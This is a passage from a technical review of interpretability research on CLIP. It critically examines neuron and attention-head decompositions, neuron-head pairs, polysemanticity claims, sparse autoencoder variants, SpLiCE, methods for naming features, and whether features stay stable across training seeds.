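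Heads with a clear label, such as letters, seasons and counting, probably do specialize, because methods with different weaknesses agree on them. These heads are a minority in every model that Madasu's team tested. It is safer not to force a label on the others. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, where they looked for heads that read text and left the intermediate heads unassigned.

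### What direct effects leave out

Gandelsman and colleagues and Balasubramanian and colleagues both analyzed only direct effects, which they list as a limitation. A late head computes its contribution from the residual stream, which already contains what earlier layers added. The decomposition would therefore attribute "charcoal gray" to the colour head even if an earlier layer had detected the grey and the head had only copied that information to the class token.

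The result on MLPs needs the same caution. Replacing the MLPs' direct effects with their averages lowers ViT-L-14's accuracy by about one percentage point, but the later heads in that experiment still received everything the MLPs had computed. The small drop therefore shows that neurons contribute little directly to the output, but it doesn't measure how much the heads depend on them.

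## What do CLIP's neurons look like when judged by their effect on the output?

CLIP's MLP neurons add little to the output directly, so most of their influence has to come through later layers. In 2024, Gandelsman and colleagues developed a way to trace a single neuron's output through the later attention heads and describe the result in words. They concluded that CLIP's neurons are polysemantic. Their measurements are informative, but they support that conclusion less strongly than they seem to.

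### Why removing a neuron is a poor test

The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to mean-ablate it, run the later layers on the altered input, and see how the output changes. This change is the neuron's indirect effect through every path to the output.

The indirect effect of a single neuron in CLIP reveals little. Many neurons encode the same concept, so the others compensate when one is removed. Later components may also change their behavior in response, which researchers call self-repair.

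Most of the evidence for self-repair comes from language models. McGrath and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they knocked out one attention layer, another attention layer's effect increased, while late MLPs that normally weaken the model's leading answer weakened it less. At middle layers, these two changes restored about 70% of the drop in the answer's score. Rushing and Nanda point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that if the network fully repairs the loss of a component with a large direct effect, it is unclear whether to call the component irrelevant, or important but compensated for.

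*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes part of this account, arguing that the opposing components already work against a component before it is removed, rather than switching on afterward. Either way, the drop in accuracy after an ablation can be much smaller than the removed component's contribution.

### Following a neuron through the later heads

The second-order effect avoids the problem by calculating a contribution from the intact network. Neuron $n$ in layer $l$ adds $p_i^{l,n}\,w^{l,n}$ to token $i$, where $p_i^{l,n}$ is its activation there. Each head $h$ in a later layer $l'$ passes some of this on as part of its head contribution. The neuron's second-order effect is the total over all these heads:

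$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\,\sum_{h}\, s_{l',h}(I)\,v_{l',h}, \qquad s_{l',h}(I) = \sum_i a_i^{l',h}(I)\,p_i^{l,n}(I), \qquad v_{l',h} = P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}$$

Here $a_i^{l',h}$ is the head's attention weight for token $i$, and $W_{VO}^{l',h}$ is the head's matrix. The vector $v_{l',h}$ depends only on the model's parameters, so it is the same for every image. The number $s_{l',h}$ changes with the image and is large only if the neuron is strongly active on tokens that the head weights heavily.

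Suppose a neuron is active on just one patch and two later heads turn its output into the fixed vectors $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$. In one image the activation is 2 and both heads give the patch a weight of 0.5, so the effect is $(3,1)$. In another image the activation is 4 and the weights are 0.5 and 0.25, so the effect is $(6,1)$. The effect has changed mostly in length and a little in direction, because the two heads contributed in different proportions. A neuron's effect through any one head has exactly one direction, but whether its total effect does too depends on how much the mix of heads varies from image to image.

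The formula treats the attention weights as fixed, although a neuron can also change which tokens the later heads attend to. It also omits a neuron's effects through later MLPs or through two heads in succession. It handles layer normalization the same way as the decomposition into heads.

### Few images, roughly one direction

Gandelsman's team ran most of their experiments on OpenAI's ViT-B-32, which has 12 layers. They averaged each neuron's second-order effects over about 5,000 ImageNet training images, then measured zero-shot accuracy on the validation set while replacing the effects of all the neurons in one layer with these averages. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10. The most influential neurons therefore come just before the attention heads with the largest direct effects on the output, which are in layers 9 to 11.

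For layer 9, the team compared this with the indirect effect:

| Effect | Accuracy after mean-ablating layer 9 | Variance explained by the first principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |

The researchers attribute the smaller loss in the indirect case to self-repair. This is plausible, though duplicate neurons within the layer can't be the reason, because the experiment removes the whole layer at once. The losses may also differ because the second-order ablation removes only the paths through the heads and keeps everything else as the intact network computed it, including the later MLPs' responses to the same neurons. If those MLPs partly cancel what the neurons send through the heads, removing only the contribution through the heads does more damage than removing both. The larger drop therefore shows that the path through the heads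 matters a lot, but not that 29.6% is the more accurate measure of the layer's importance.

To find out how often a neuron matters, the team kept each neuron's effect on the images where it was largest and replaced it with the average on all the others. Accuracy hardly changed. When they instead replaced the effect only on the 100 images where it was largest, accuracy dropped significantly. They concluded that each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. A neuron this selective need not be specific to one concept, because 2% of ImageNet's validation set, which has 1,000 classes of equal size, would be enough images to fill 20 classes.

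The effect of a neuron also stays close to one direction in the joint space. The team approximated it as

$$\phi_n^l(I) \approx x_n^l(I)\,r_n^l + b_n^l$$

where $b_n^l$ is the neuron's average effect, $r_n^l$ is the first principal component of its largest effects, and $x_n^l(I)$ is a number that depends on the image. Replacing every neuron's effect in a layer with this approximation barely lowered accuracy. That is a little surprising, since the first component explains only 48.2% of the variance in layer 9. Perhaps the other half matters little for telling ImageNet classes apart, or perhaps it averages out over the thousands of neurons in the layer. For finer distinctions, a single direction might be a worse summary.

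The same properties held in a ViT-L-14 trained on LAION, although the largest drop was smaller and the effects were spread over more layers. The ablations of layers 8 to 10 also followed the same trends on ImageNet-R, which contains sketches, cartoons and statues of ImageNet's objects, so the same layers matter for drawings as for photographs. Goh's team had reported that single neurons in the ResNet respond to both a photograph and a drawing of the same thing, but these ablations don't show that for neurons in the ViT.

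### Putting a neuron's direction into words

Since $r_n^l$ lies in the joint space, one can try to write it as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings:

$$r_n^l \approx \sum_{j} \gamma_j^{l,n}\, M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$$

Only $m$ of the coefficients $\gamma_j^{l,n}$ may differ from zero. Gandelsman and colleagues chose the texts with orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm from 1993:

1. Start with the whole direction as the remainder.
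2. Find the text whose embedding has the largest dot product with the remainder, whether positive or negative.
3. Refit the coefficients of all the texts chosen so far, so that their weighted sum comes as close as possible to the original direction.
4. Subtract this sum from the direction to get the new remainder, and return to step 2 until there are $m$ texts.

TextSpan describes how a head's many output vectors vary, whereas this procedure describes one vector, using signed coefficients. A negative coefficient means that the direction points away from the text, but the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. For neuron 974, sentences about races got negative coefficients and one about a hammerhead shark got a positive one. With single words instead of sentences, "runners" and "races" were positive and "dolphin" was negative. Both lists put racing and sea animals at opposite ends, which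 is probably all we can conclude from them.

The team tried three pools of candidate texts: the 10,000 most common English words, the 30,000 most common, and about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the ImageNet classes. They used between 4 and 128 texts per neuron. With few texts per neuron, the image descriptions worked better than the words, but with more texts they worked equally well. With 128 texts, accuracy came close to the original model's. But 128 texts is a very long description of one neuron. Also, all three pools consist of meaningful texts, so we can't tell how well 128 arbitrary directions would have worked.

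These are some of the results for layer 9:

| Neuron | Top words | Some of the top descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "snowy", "frost", "closings", "advent" | "Picture with falling snowflakes", "Photograph taken during a holiday service" |
| 391 | "woodworking", "cedar", "heirloom"; away from "swelling" | "Image with a traditional wooden sled", "Image with a wooden cutting board" |
| 2137 | "refreshments", "gelatin", "sour", "cosmopolitan" | "Photo with a lime garnish", "Close-up photo of a melting popsicle" |
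| 2914 | "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus", "cabriolet" | "Photo that features a stretch limousine", "Image capturing a suit with pinstripes" |

A segmentation experiment gives some independent support for the directions. For each class name, the team took the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions point most closely toward or away from the name's embedding, and averaged maps of where those neurons are active in the image. The averaged maps classified 78.1% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 76.5% for maps made from head contributions. The method chose neurons by their directions but drew the outline from their activations, so it would have failed if the two were unrelated.

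### One broad concept or several?

Neuron 2914 points towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet", a type of car. Gandelsman and colleagues take this as a sign of polysemanticity. The word lists cannot establish it, though, because matching pursuit returns as many texts as the user asks for, so even a neuron for exactly one concept would get a list of 128 texts.

A simple example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a neuron's direction is $(1,1)$, with "yacht" at $(1,0)$ and "cabriolet" at $(0,1)$. If the pool contains only these two words, the algorithm needs both, and the neuron looks like a mixture of boats and cars. If the pool also contains "vehicle" at $(0.7,0.7)$, the algorithm picks that word first and needs nothing else, so the same neuron appears to have a single meaning.

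Several of the neurons in the table look more like one broad topic than like several concepts. "Snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent" all fit winter, and neuron 391 seems to be mainly about wood. Money is a possible theme for neuron 2914, since it would fit yachts, convertibles, stretch limousines and pinstripe suits, though not the fourth description, about the neck folds of a bullmastiff. Goh's team had described their multimodal neurons similarly, as topics that cover many associated things.

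The images with the largest second-order effects are better evidence than the word list, because the text pool had no influence on which images these were. For neuron 2914 they include both cars and boats, and the top 50 also include concepts missing from the top four texts. Since the neuron has a large effect for cars and boats separately, the images also rule out the possibility that the word list was an artefact of a direction halfway between "yacht" and "cabriolet", which might match neither kind of picture.

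The images don't show whether cars and boats are two concepts here or one. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a similar case, a neuron that responds to "airplane" and "airport", which could count as two concepts or as the single concept of aviation. It also describes a neuron that responds to both doughnuts and carrots, which are harder to group under one concept. For neuron 2914, one could check whether trains, bicycles and cheap cars also produce large effects. If they do, "vehicle" is a good description. If only cars and boats do, polysemanticity is the better explanation. The strongest images alone can't settle this because they don't show what else the neuron responds to.

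*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, allows that a model may use concepts that have no natural description in human terms. Two things that seem unrelated to us may share something useful for matching pictures to captions, so a neuron that looks polysemantic might be monosemantic for a concept we have no word for. This is hard to rule out, but it could be said of any mixture, which makes it too easy to invoke. It seems more useful to ask whether the model distinguishes the two things elsewhere, and CLIP can certainly tell a yacht from a convertible. Such overlaps can mislead the classifier when an image of one class contains things that share neurons with another.

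In the same study, the researchers also selected the layer 9 neurons that had an unusually large effect for a given image and combined their word lists. Between 29 and 59 neurons qualified in the images they show. That is less than 2% of the layer, largely because they set the threshold at the 98th percentile. The highest-scoring word for each image appeared in the lists of only one or two neurons. Many neurons may still encode the same concept, because their lists can use different words for it. With a pool of 30,000 words, one neuron can get "yacht" where another gets "boat".

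Some neurons in CLIP's vision transformers are quite likely polysemantic, but the study doesn't report how many. It prints word lists for eight neurons from one layer, and the 18% that Goh's team counted was for a ResNet.

### Pairs of neurons and heads in the ResNet

The multimodal neurons that Goh's team found in CLIP's ResNets sit directly before attention pooling, so they can affect the output only through the pooling heads. In 2025 Bu and Gandelsman used this to split each neuron's effect by head. They mainly studied RN50x16, a larger CLIP ResNet than the RN50-x4 that Goh's team examined.

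Let $z_i^n$ be the activation of neuron $n$ at location $i$, and $a_i^h$ the weight that head $h$ gives to this location. (One of the "locations" is the average of all the others.) Each head's matrix has one row per neuron, $W_{VO}^{n,h}$. The contribution of a neuron-head pair is then

$$r^{n,h}(I) = \left(\sum_{i=0}^{K} a_i^h(I)\, z_i^n(I)\right) W_{VO}^{n,h}$$

and the contributions of all the pairs add up to the image representation. With 48 heads, RN50x16 has about 147,000 pairs.

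Bu and Gandelsman argue that a pair is a cleaner unit than either of its parts. There are far fewer heads than concepts, so each head has to serve many concepts. A neuron, in turn, sends its activation through all 48 heads, and each head may turn it in a different direction. To test this, they replaced the contributions with approximations that use one or more fixed directions and measured accuracy on ImageNet:

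| Approximation | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |

The perfect score for pairs follows from the formula above, where the bracket is a number and the row of the matrix is fixed, so a pair can write in only one direction. For neurons, one direction was enough in the vision transformer, but in RN50x16 it lowered accuracy by almost four percentage points, and even with four directions accuracy reached only 70.0%. If RN50-x4 is similar, neuron 244 may have more than one direction for Spider-Man. The same activation could move the output towards somewhat different texts, depending on which heads attend to the part of the image where the neuron is active.

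Pairs also preserve accuracy better than neurons when most components are ablated. Keeping a fixed 20% of the pairs and mean-ablating the rest lowered accuracy by only about 5%, though that 20% is still about 29,000 pairs. When 10% of each were kept, accuracy was nearly 38 percentage points higher with pairs than with neurons. Some advantage was to be expected, because keeping a neuron means keeping all 48 of its pairs, including those that aren't useful.

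Neuron 624 is the best example of what pairing a neuron with a head can add. Its top images show butterflies, and its text decomposition begins with "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". When it is paired with head 21, the top images mostly show clothing with butterflies on it. Head 21 alone gets the unhelpful labels "slr", "vantage" and "jetta". The pair therefore seems to represent a narrower version of what the neuron represents, but this is visible only in the images. The pair's text decomposition contains nothing like "clothing", and its direction is much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing".

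A neuron's word list can be misleading. The top images for neuron 2384 show network routers, but its leading words are "kobe", "alfa" and "redmond", which make it look clearly polysemantic. When the neuron is paired with head 35, its leading word is "routers". The list for the neuron alone may mislead partly because it describes only the neuron's first principal component, and neurons in this model use several directions.

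To look for more narrow pairs, Bu and Gandelsman picked six neurons at random from thirty whose directions matched an English word well. They had ChatGPT compare the top images of each neuron with those of its 48 pairs, then inspected about five pairs per neuron themselves. They found several narrower concepts for every neuron. Because they used ChatGPT's descriptions to choose which pairs to inspect, this shows that such pairs exist but not how common they are.

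Two applications test whether the directions of pairs track real properties of images. In a dataset of car photographs, the researchers measured how much the five pairs closest to the word "yellow" contributed to the output. This contribution correlated at 0.85 with whether the cars were yellow, and the same test for "convertible" gave 0.71. The second application was segmentation on PASCAL Context, a dataset of scenes with many labelled objects, scored by the average overlap between predicted and true regions. Neuron maps alone scored 16.5% and head maps alone 24.7%. Multiplying the two together gave 26.2%, only slightly above heads alone. That combination used 20,000 pairs per class, and with 100 pairs it scored 20.0%. If each class had a few clean pairs of its own, the shorter list would probably have scored higher.

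Bu and Gandelsman acknowledge that the pairs remain polysemantic. As a rough measure, they took the ten images with the largest contribution for each neuron and each pair, and calculated how tightly the images' embeddings cluster. They report that far more pairs than neurons have tight clusters. But this is a raw count, and there are 48 times as many pairs as neurons, so the count would be higher for pairs even if the same proportion of each had tight clusters. The ten images also came from a set of only 1,000, about one per ImageNet class, so even if a neuron responded to a single class, most of its top ten images would be of something else.

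The choice of images also complicates comparisons between models, because a unit can look mixed simply when the test set has few pictures of what it responds to best. *CoE* (2025), which scores how mixed the visual concepts in a network are, found CLIP's ResNet-50 more polysemantic than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It represented each concept by 15 patches from ImageNet pictures, which match the ImageNet model's training data but only a narrow part of CLIP's. The paper suggests that this mismatch and the much wider range of things each CLIP concept has to cover both inflated CLIP's score.

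## How are sparse features learned from CLIP, and does retraining find the same ones?

If the superposition hypothesis is right, CLIP stores many concepts as directions spread across its neurons and heads, and a concept need not match any single neuron, head or neuron-head pair. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network meant to recover such directions. It is trained on a large collection of CLIP's activation vectors, while CLIP stays unchanged. Each unit of the SAE is a sparse feature, with a direction and an activation that measures how strongly that direction is present in an image.

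### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector into a list of feature activations, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from that list. In the formulation used in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), $v$ is an activation vector with $d$ coordinates, and $z$ holds the activations of $\omega$ sparse features:

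$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}z + b$$

Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $b$ is a learned offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. Because of the ReLU, each feature's activation is either zero or positive. The reconstruction $\hat v$ is the offset plus a weighted sum of the active features' directions.

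Training adjusts the two matrices and the offset to minimize

$$L(v) = \lVert v-\hat v\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

over the whole collection of vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the activations, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most of them to exactly zero for any one image. The directions also need a limit on their length, because an SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by making the activations smaller and the directions longer.

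The number of features is usually several times the number of coordinates. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* covers ratios from 1 to 64. For the class token of ViT-L-14, which has 1,024 coordinates, a ratio of 64 means 65,536 features.

The loss doesn't use words, labels or concepts. Researchers hope that an SAE limited to a few directions per image will learn the ones that CLIP itself combines. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Discover-then-Name* that sparsity doesn't guarantee that a person can interpret the features, though they found many of theirs interpretable.

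An SAE can separate concepts that can't be separated by reading off coordinates. For example, suppose a model stores three concepts in two dimensions, along $(1,0)$, $(-0.5,0.87)$ and $(-0.5,-0.87)$, which point to the corners of a triangle.

| Concept present at strength 2 | Activation vector | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Second | (−1, 1.73) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Third | (−1, −1.73) | (0, 0, 2) |

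The first coordinate responds to all three concepts and the second coordinate to two of them. A −1 on the first coordinate alone doesn't show whether the second or the third concept is present, but an SAE that has learned the three directions can distinguish them. For the vector $(-1,1.73)$, the dot products with the directions are −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves $(0,2,0)$. The decoder then returns 2 times the second direction, $(-0.5,0.87)$, which equals the original vector up to rounding.

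Reconstruction alone does not single out this answer. The three directions add up to zero, so the activations $(1,3,1)$ rebuild the same vector as $(0,2,0)$. The penalty rules out $(1,3,1)$ because its activations sum to 5 instead of 2.

The encoder in this example can fail when two concepts are present together. If the first concept is present at strength 1 and the second at strength 2, the activation vector is $(0,1.73)$. The correct answer is $(1,2,0)$, but the dot products are 0, 1.5 and −1.5, so the encoder misses the first concept and underestimates the second. Such errors are smaller with hundreds of dimensions, where the directions can be almost perpendicular.

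### TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka

The penalty makes the SAE slightly underestimate every active feature. For example, if a single feature is active and its correct activation is 2, the loss at activation $z$ is $(2-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 2-\lambda/2$. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists this shrinkage as the penalty's main limitation.

A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input, setting the rest to zero. This avoids the shrinkage but gives every image the same number of features, whether it shows a crowded market or an empty sky. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch instead, keeping the $Bk$ largest activations across $B$ images.

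Suppose $k$ is 2 and a batch has two images, the first with activations 5, 4, 3 and 0.2 and the second with 6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first image and 6 and 0.3 for the second. BatchTopK keeps 6, 5, 4 and 3, so the busier first image gets three features and the simpler second image gets one. After training, one fixed threshold replaces the ranking because, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, an image's features should not depend on which other images are in the batch.

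*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that BatchTopK reconstructs better than TopK at the same average sparsity. It infers from the similar design that the features should be about as interpretable, but does not test this directly. The most relevant comparison for image-text models is *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025), which applies five methods for learning directions to CLIP and three related models, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. BatchTopK was slightly better than the other methods at combining good reconstruction with few active features, and it and TopK needed less tuning than the rest.

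Some features become dead during training, meaning they no longer activate on any input. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a study of language models, describes an extra loss term that trains inactive features to reconstruct part of the remaining error. This term removed almost all dead features by the end of training.

Feature absorption is a harder problem, and it results from the preference for few active features. Suppose "dog" lies along $(1,0)$ and what distinguishes greyhounds from other dogs lies along $(0,1)$. A picture of a greyhound then gives $(1,1)$. If the SAE has one feature for each direction, both are active at 1, and the penalty is 2. A single greyhound feature along $(0.71,0.71)$ rebuilds the same vector with an activation of 1.41. The lower-penalty solution therefore has a "dog" feature that is active for every dog except greyhounds. Someone looking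 at its top images would label it "dog" and miss the exception.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, reduce absorption by putting the features in a fixed order and asking several prefixes of the list to reconstruct the input on their own:

$$\mathcal{R}(v) = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert v-\hat v_{1:m}\rVert_2$$

Here $\hat v_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a list of sizes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, the sizes are 1/16, 3/16, 7/16 and all of the features. If "dog" is in the first group and "greyhound" comes later, the first group can only reconstruct a greyhound by activating "dog". Early features therefore tend to be broader than later ones.

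*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests this on synthetic data in which specific concepts always occur together with a general one. In an ordinary SAE with as many features as true concepts, the general feature did not activate when one of its specific features was active. The Matryoshka version avoided this. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, on a language model, Matryoshka training substantially reduced absorption and feature splitting (the division of one concept among several features) but did not eliminate such problems.

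### Where the SAE is attached

An SAE can learn from any vector that CLIP computes, and the choice determines what its features describe.

One can train a sparse autoencoder on the class token in the residual stream, as *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* does after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23 of ViT-L-14. Each feature then describes what the class token has collected about the whole image up to that layer. The feature's direction lies in the residual stream, so one can't compare it with a text embedding without first mapping it into the joint space. Multiplying it by $P$ does this, but the resulting vector only accounts for the feature's direct effect.

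If the SAE learns from the image patches instead, each patch gets its own feature activations, so one can map where a feature is active. Measuring the feature's activity in the whole image then requires combining the patches' activations, for example by averaging them. Patches are also the right choice for systems that connect an image encoder to a language model, such as LLaVA, which passes CLIP's patch tokens to the language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* therefore uses a separate SAE, trained on two randomly chosen tokens from each image, to influence LLaVA's answers.

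Features learned from the final embedding, after the projection, have directions that already lie in the joint image-text space. Researchers can therefore compare them with text directly and compute the same features for captions and images, although most are active mainly for one of the two. But this embedding is the sum of everything the network has added, so the features don't show where in the image a concept is or which layers and heads contributed it. Training on the output of a single attention head keeps some of that information.

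These choices make it hard to apply one study's results to another. A "dog" feature in the final embedding and a "dog" feature in the layer 11 patches can have the same top images, even though the first describes the encoder's output and the second describes an intermediate result that later layers still process.

### Using words as the directions

An SAE learns its directions first, and researchers then have to work out what they mean. SpLiCE starts from known meanings instead. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP's embeddings of 15,000 words and short phrases as the directions and describes each image as a sum of a few of them. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts this fixed dictionary with Rao and colleagues' method, which learns its directions.

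Bhalla's team took the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, a public dataset of image-text pairs. They removed near-duplicates, meaning entries whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9. For an image embedding $v$, SpLiCE then solves

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \lVert Cw-v\rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

where the columns of $C$ are the text embeddings and $w$ holds the weights. The penalty is the same as in an SAE, but no encoder estimates the weights in a single step. A solver has to find them for each image separately.

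The weights can't be negative, because it is often unclear what a negative concept would mean. "Tiger", for example, has no opposite. In tests, allowing negative weights slightly improved the reconstruction but added concepts that did not appear in the image.

Image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the joint space. The cosine similarity between two images is clearly positive, as it is between two captions, but between an image and a caption it is usually closer to zero. A sum of text embeddings restricted to positive weights therefore can't easily reach the image region. To correct for this, SpLiCE subtracts the average image embedding from the images and the average vocabulary embedding from the texts, then rescales both to length 1.

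The method also assumes that CLIP represents combinations of concepts by adding them up. To check this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and approximated the combined image's embedding as a weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings. For ImageNet pictures, the average weights were 0.48 and 0.45, so both pictures counted about equally. The best weighted sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the real embedding, which leaves about 42% of the squared length unexplained. Shrinking the pictures and adding blank space may account for some of that. The assumption seems to be only a decent approximation.

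SpLiCE describes each image with between 5 and 20 concepts. For example, it described curly-coated retrievers, a breed with tight black curls, with "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Zero-shot accuracy stayed close to CLIP's own when SpLiCE reconstructions replaced the image embeddings. But the reconstructions were often no closer to the original embeddings than reconstructions made from 15,000 random directions.

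Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to CLIP also encoding things that have no meaning, such as camera angle or lighting, which they say a vocabulary of concepts rightly ignores. That may be partly true, but CLIP may also distinguish many meaningful visual properties that have no common one- or two-word name. These results can't separate the two explanations. Many ImageNet classes are species such as the red-breasted merganser, and adding the class names to the vocabulary improved accuracy significantly, which is direct evidence that missing words matter.

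SpLiCE therefore doesn't require naming directions, but it can't find concepts that are missing from its list. It also has no training run of its own. It solves a convex problem, so different starting points lead to the same best fit, whereas training an SAE can lead to different solutions.

### Three ways to name a sparse feature

An SAE's features come without labels, so researchers have to name thousands of them automatically. Each of the three main approaches can fail in a different way.

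Rao and colleagues compared directions with words. They trained SAEs on the final image features of CLIP models, using CC3M, a dataset of about three million captioned images. They then gave each feature the word whose embedding lies closest to its direction $d_j$:

$$s_j = \arg\max_{t\in V}\ \cos\big(d_j,\ M_{\text{text}}(t)\big)$$

The vocabulary $V$ contained the 20,000 most frequent English words. Naming features this way needs no images, and the names often fit well. For example, the top images for a feature named "asleep" showed sleeping animals of different species in several datasets that the SAE had not been trained on. But the researchers chose such examples from features with a high cosine similarity to their names. In a user study, participants found a common concept in the top images less often when this similarity was low. Some features had no consistent concept, although the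 formula still gives them names.

Other errors come from the vocabulary. Two features got the name "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao's team added those two phrases to the vocabulary, each feature got the right one. When they removed the word for bridges, the names became "prague", a city with a famous arch bridge, and "lisbon", which has a famous suspension bridge. A reader who saw only the name "prague" might conclude that CLIP has a feature for the city.

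The team also built classifiers that use only the feature activations. With CLIP's ResNet-50, this classifier reached 72.9% on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for one that used CLIP's features directly. This shows that the SAE preserves nearly all the information that matters for the task. The classifier never uses the features' names, so the researchers tested those on SUN Attributes, a dataset of scenes with labelled properties. They measured how well the images that activate a feature overlap with the images labelled with its name. The score was 18.3, slightly lower than the 22.0 for images that CLIP retrieved from the attribute names alone.

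Directions can be compared with words only if they lie in the joint space. For an SAE inside the encoder, researchers usually show a multimodal language model the images that most activate a feature and ask what they have in common. The resulting description can be a whole phrase, but it may name something that often appears with the concept instead of the concept itself.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature whose top images showed birds sitting on flowering branches. The description was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", although the feature was active on the branches. Goh's team had already found a related problem in CLIP's neurons. The strongest activations of one neuron gave a misleading picture of its more common, weaker ones.

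Ferrando's team proposed a third approach, which uses no example images. They give the image encoder a blank white picture and add the feature's direction, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the residual stream at every patch:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha\, d_j \quad\text{for every patch } i$$

The language model connected to the encoder then describes the encoder's output. For the feature above, it described a dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small dark berries. Because the picture is blank, it contains no bird that could cause confusion.

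The researchers checked for this confusion in the 300 features where the two methods' descriptions differed most in how well they matched the active regions. For 125 of these, steering produced a description of a background, while the top images, with the active regions highlighted, produced a description of an animal. Covering the inactive parts of the images reduced the number to 23. These figures are for Gemma 3, and they don't show how often the error occurs in general, because the 300 features were the most extreme of several thousand.

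Overall, steering alone produced worse descriptions than the top images did. One of the tests generates new pictures from a description and measures how likely the feature is to be more active for such a picture than for a random one, with 0.5 as chance level:

| Source of the description | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on a blank image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top images with active regions highlighted | 0.791 | 0.775 |
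| Steering applied to those top images | 0.838 | 0.833 |

This test somewhat favours top images, because it measures what activates a feature, while steering shows what a feature causes the rest of the system to do. Steering still calls for caution, because no real picture puts the encoder in the same state as a blank image with one direction added everywhere, so the language model has to interpret something it has never encountered. Descriptions also improved when the language model had 27 billion parameters instead of 4 billion, so their quality depends partly on the language model, and a poor description doesn't show that the feature is meaningless. Randomly chosen directions did much worse, so the descriptions do reflect the feature to some extent.

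The combined method in the last row is probably the best available, but it still leaves many features unexplained. Ferrando's team picked the best of the three descriptions for each feature and discarded features whose best description scored below a modest threshold, which left about 5,000 of 7,690. None of this has been shown for CLIP itself. Gemma 3's encoder is a SigLIP model, and CLIP has no language model attached, so applying the method to CLIP would require a system such as LLaVA.

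### Do two training runs find the same features?

Heads and neurons are fixed parts of a model, so two researchers who study neuron 244 of RN50-x4 are looking at the same thing, even if they disagree about what it means. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts with random weights, so two researchers who each train one on the same CLIP model will get different lists of features. The random choices depend on a starting number, called the seed, which has nothing to do with CLIP. If a feature appears with one seed but not another, it is hard to claim that it is a unit of the model.

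Papadimitriou and colleagues measured how much the lists differ. Given the directions $d_1,\dots,d_c$ from one run and $d'_1,\dots,d'_c$ from another, they paired every direction in one list with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that makes the directions in each pair as similar as possible overall:

$$\text{Stability} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\big\langle d_i,\ d'_{\pi(i)}\big\rangle$$

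The team trained five SAEs with 4,096 features each on the final embeddings of SigLIP2, changing only the seed. The average stability was 0.16, where 1 would mean that two runs found the same directions, even in a different order.

This score is low, but most of the features were hardly ever active. The 512 features with the highest average activation accounted for about 99% of all activation. When the researchers compared only the top 512 from each run, stability was 0.92. Together, the two stability scores imply that the other 3,584 features had an average similarity of about 0.05 at most, so they were practically unrelated across runs.

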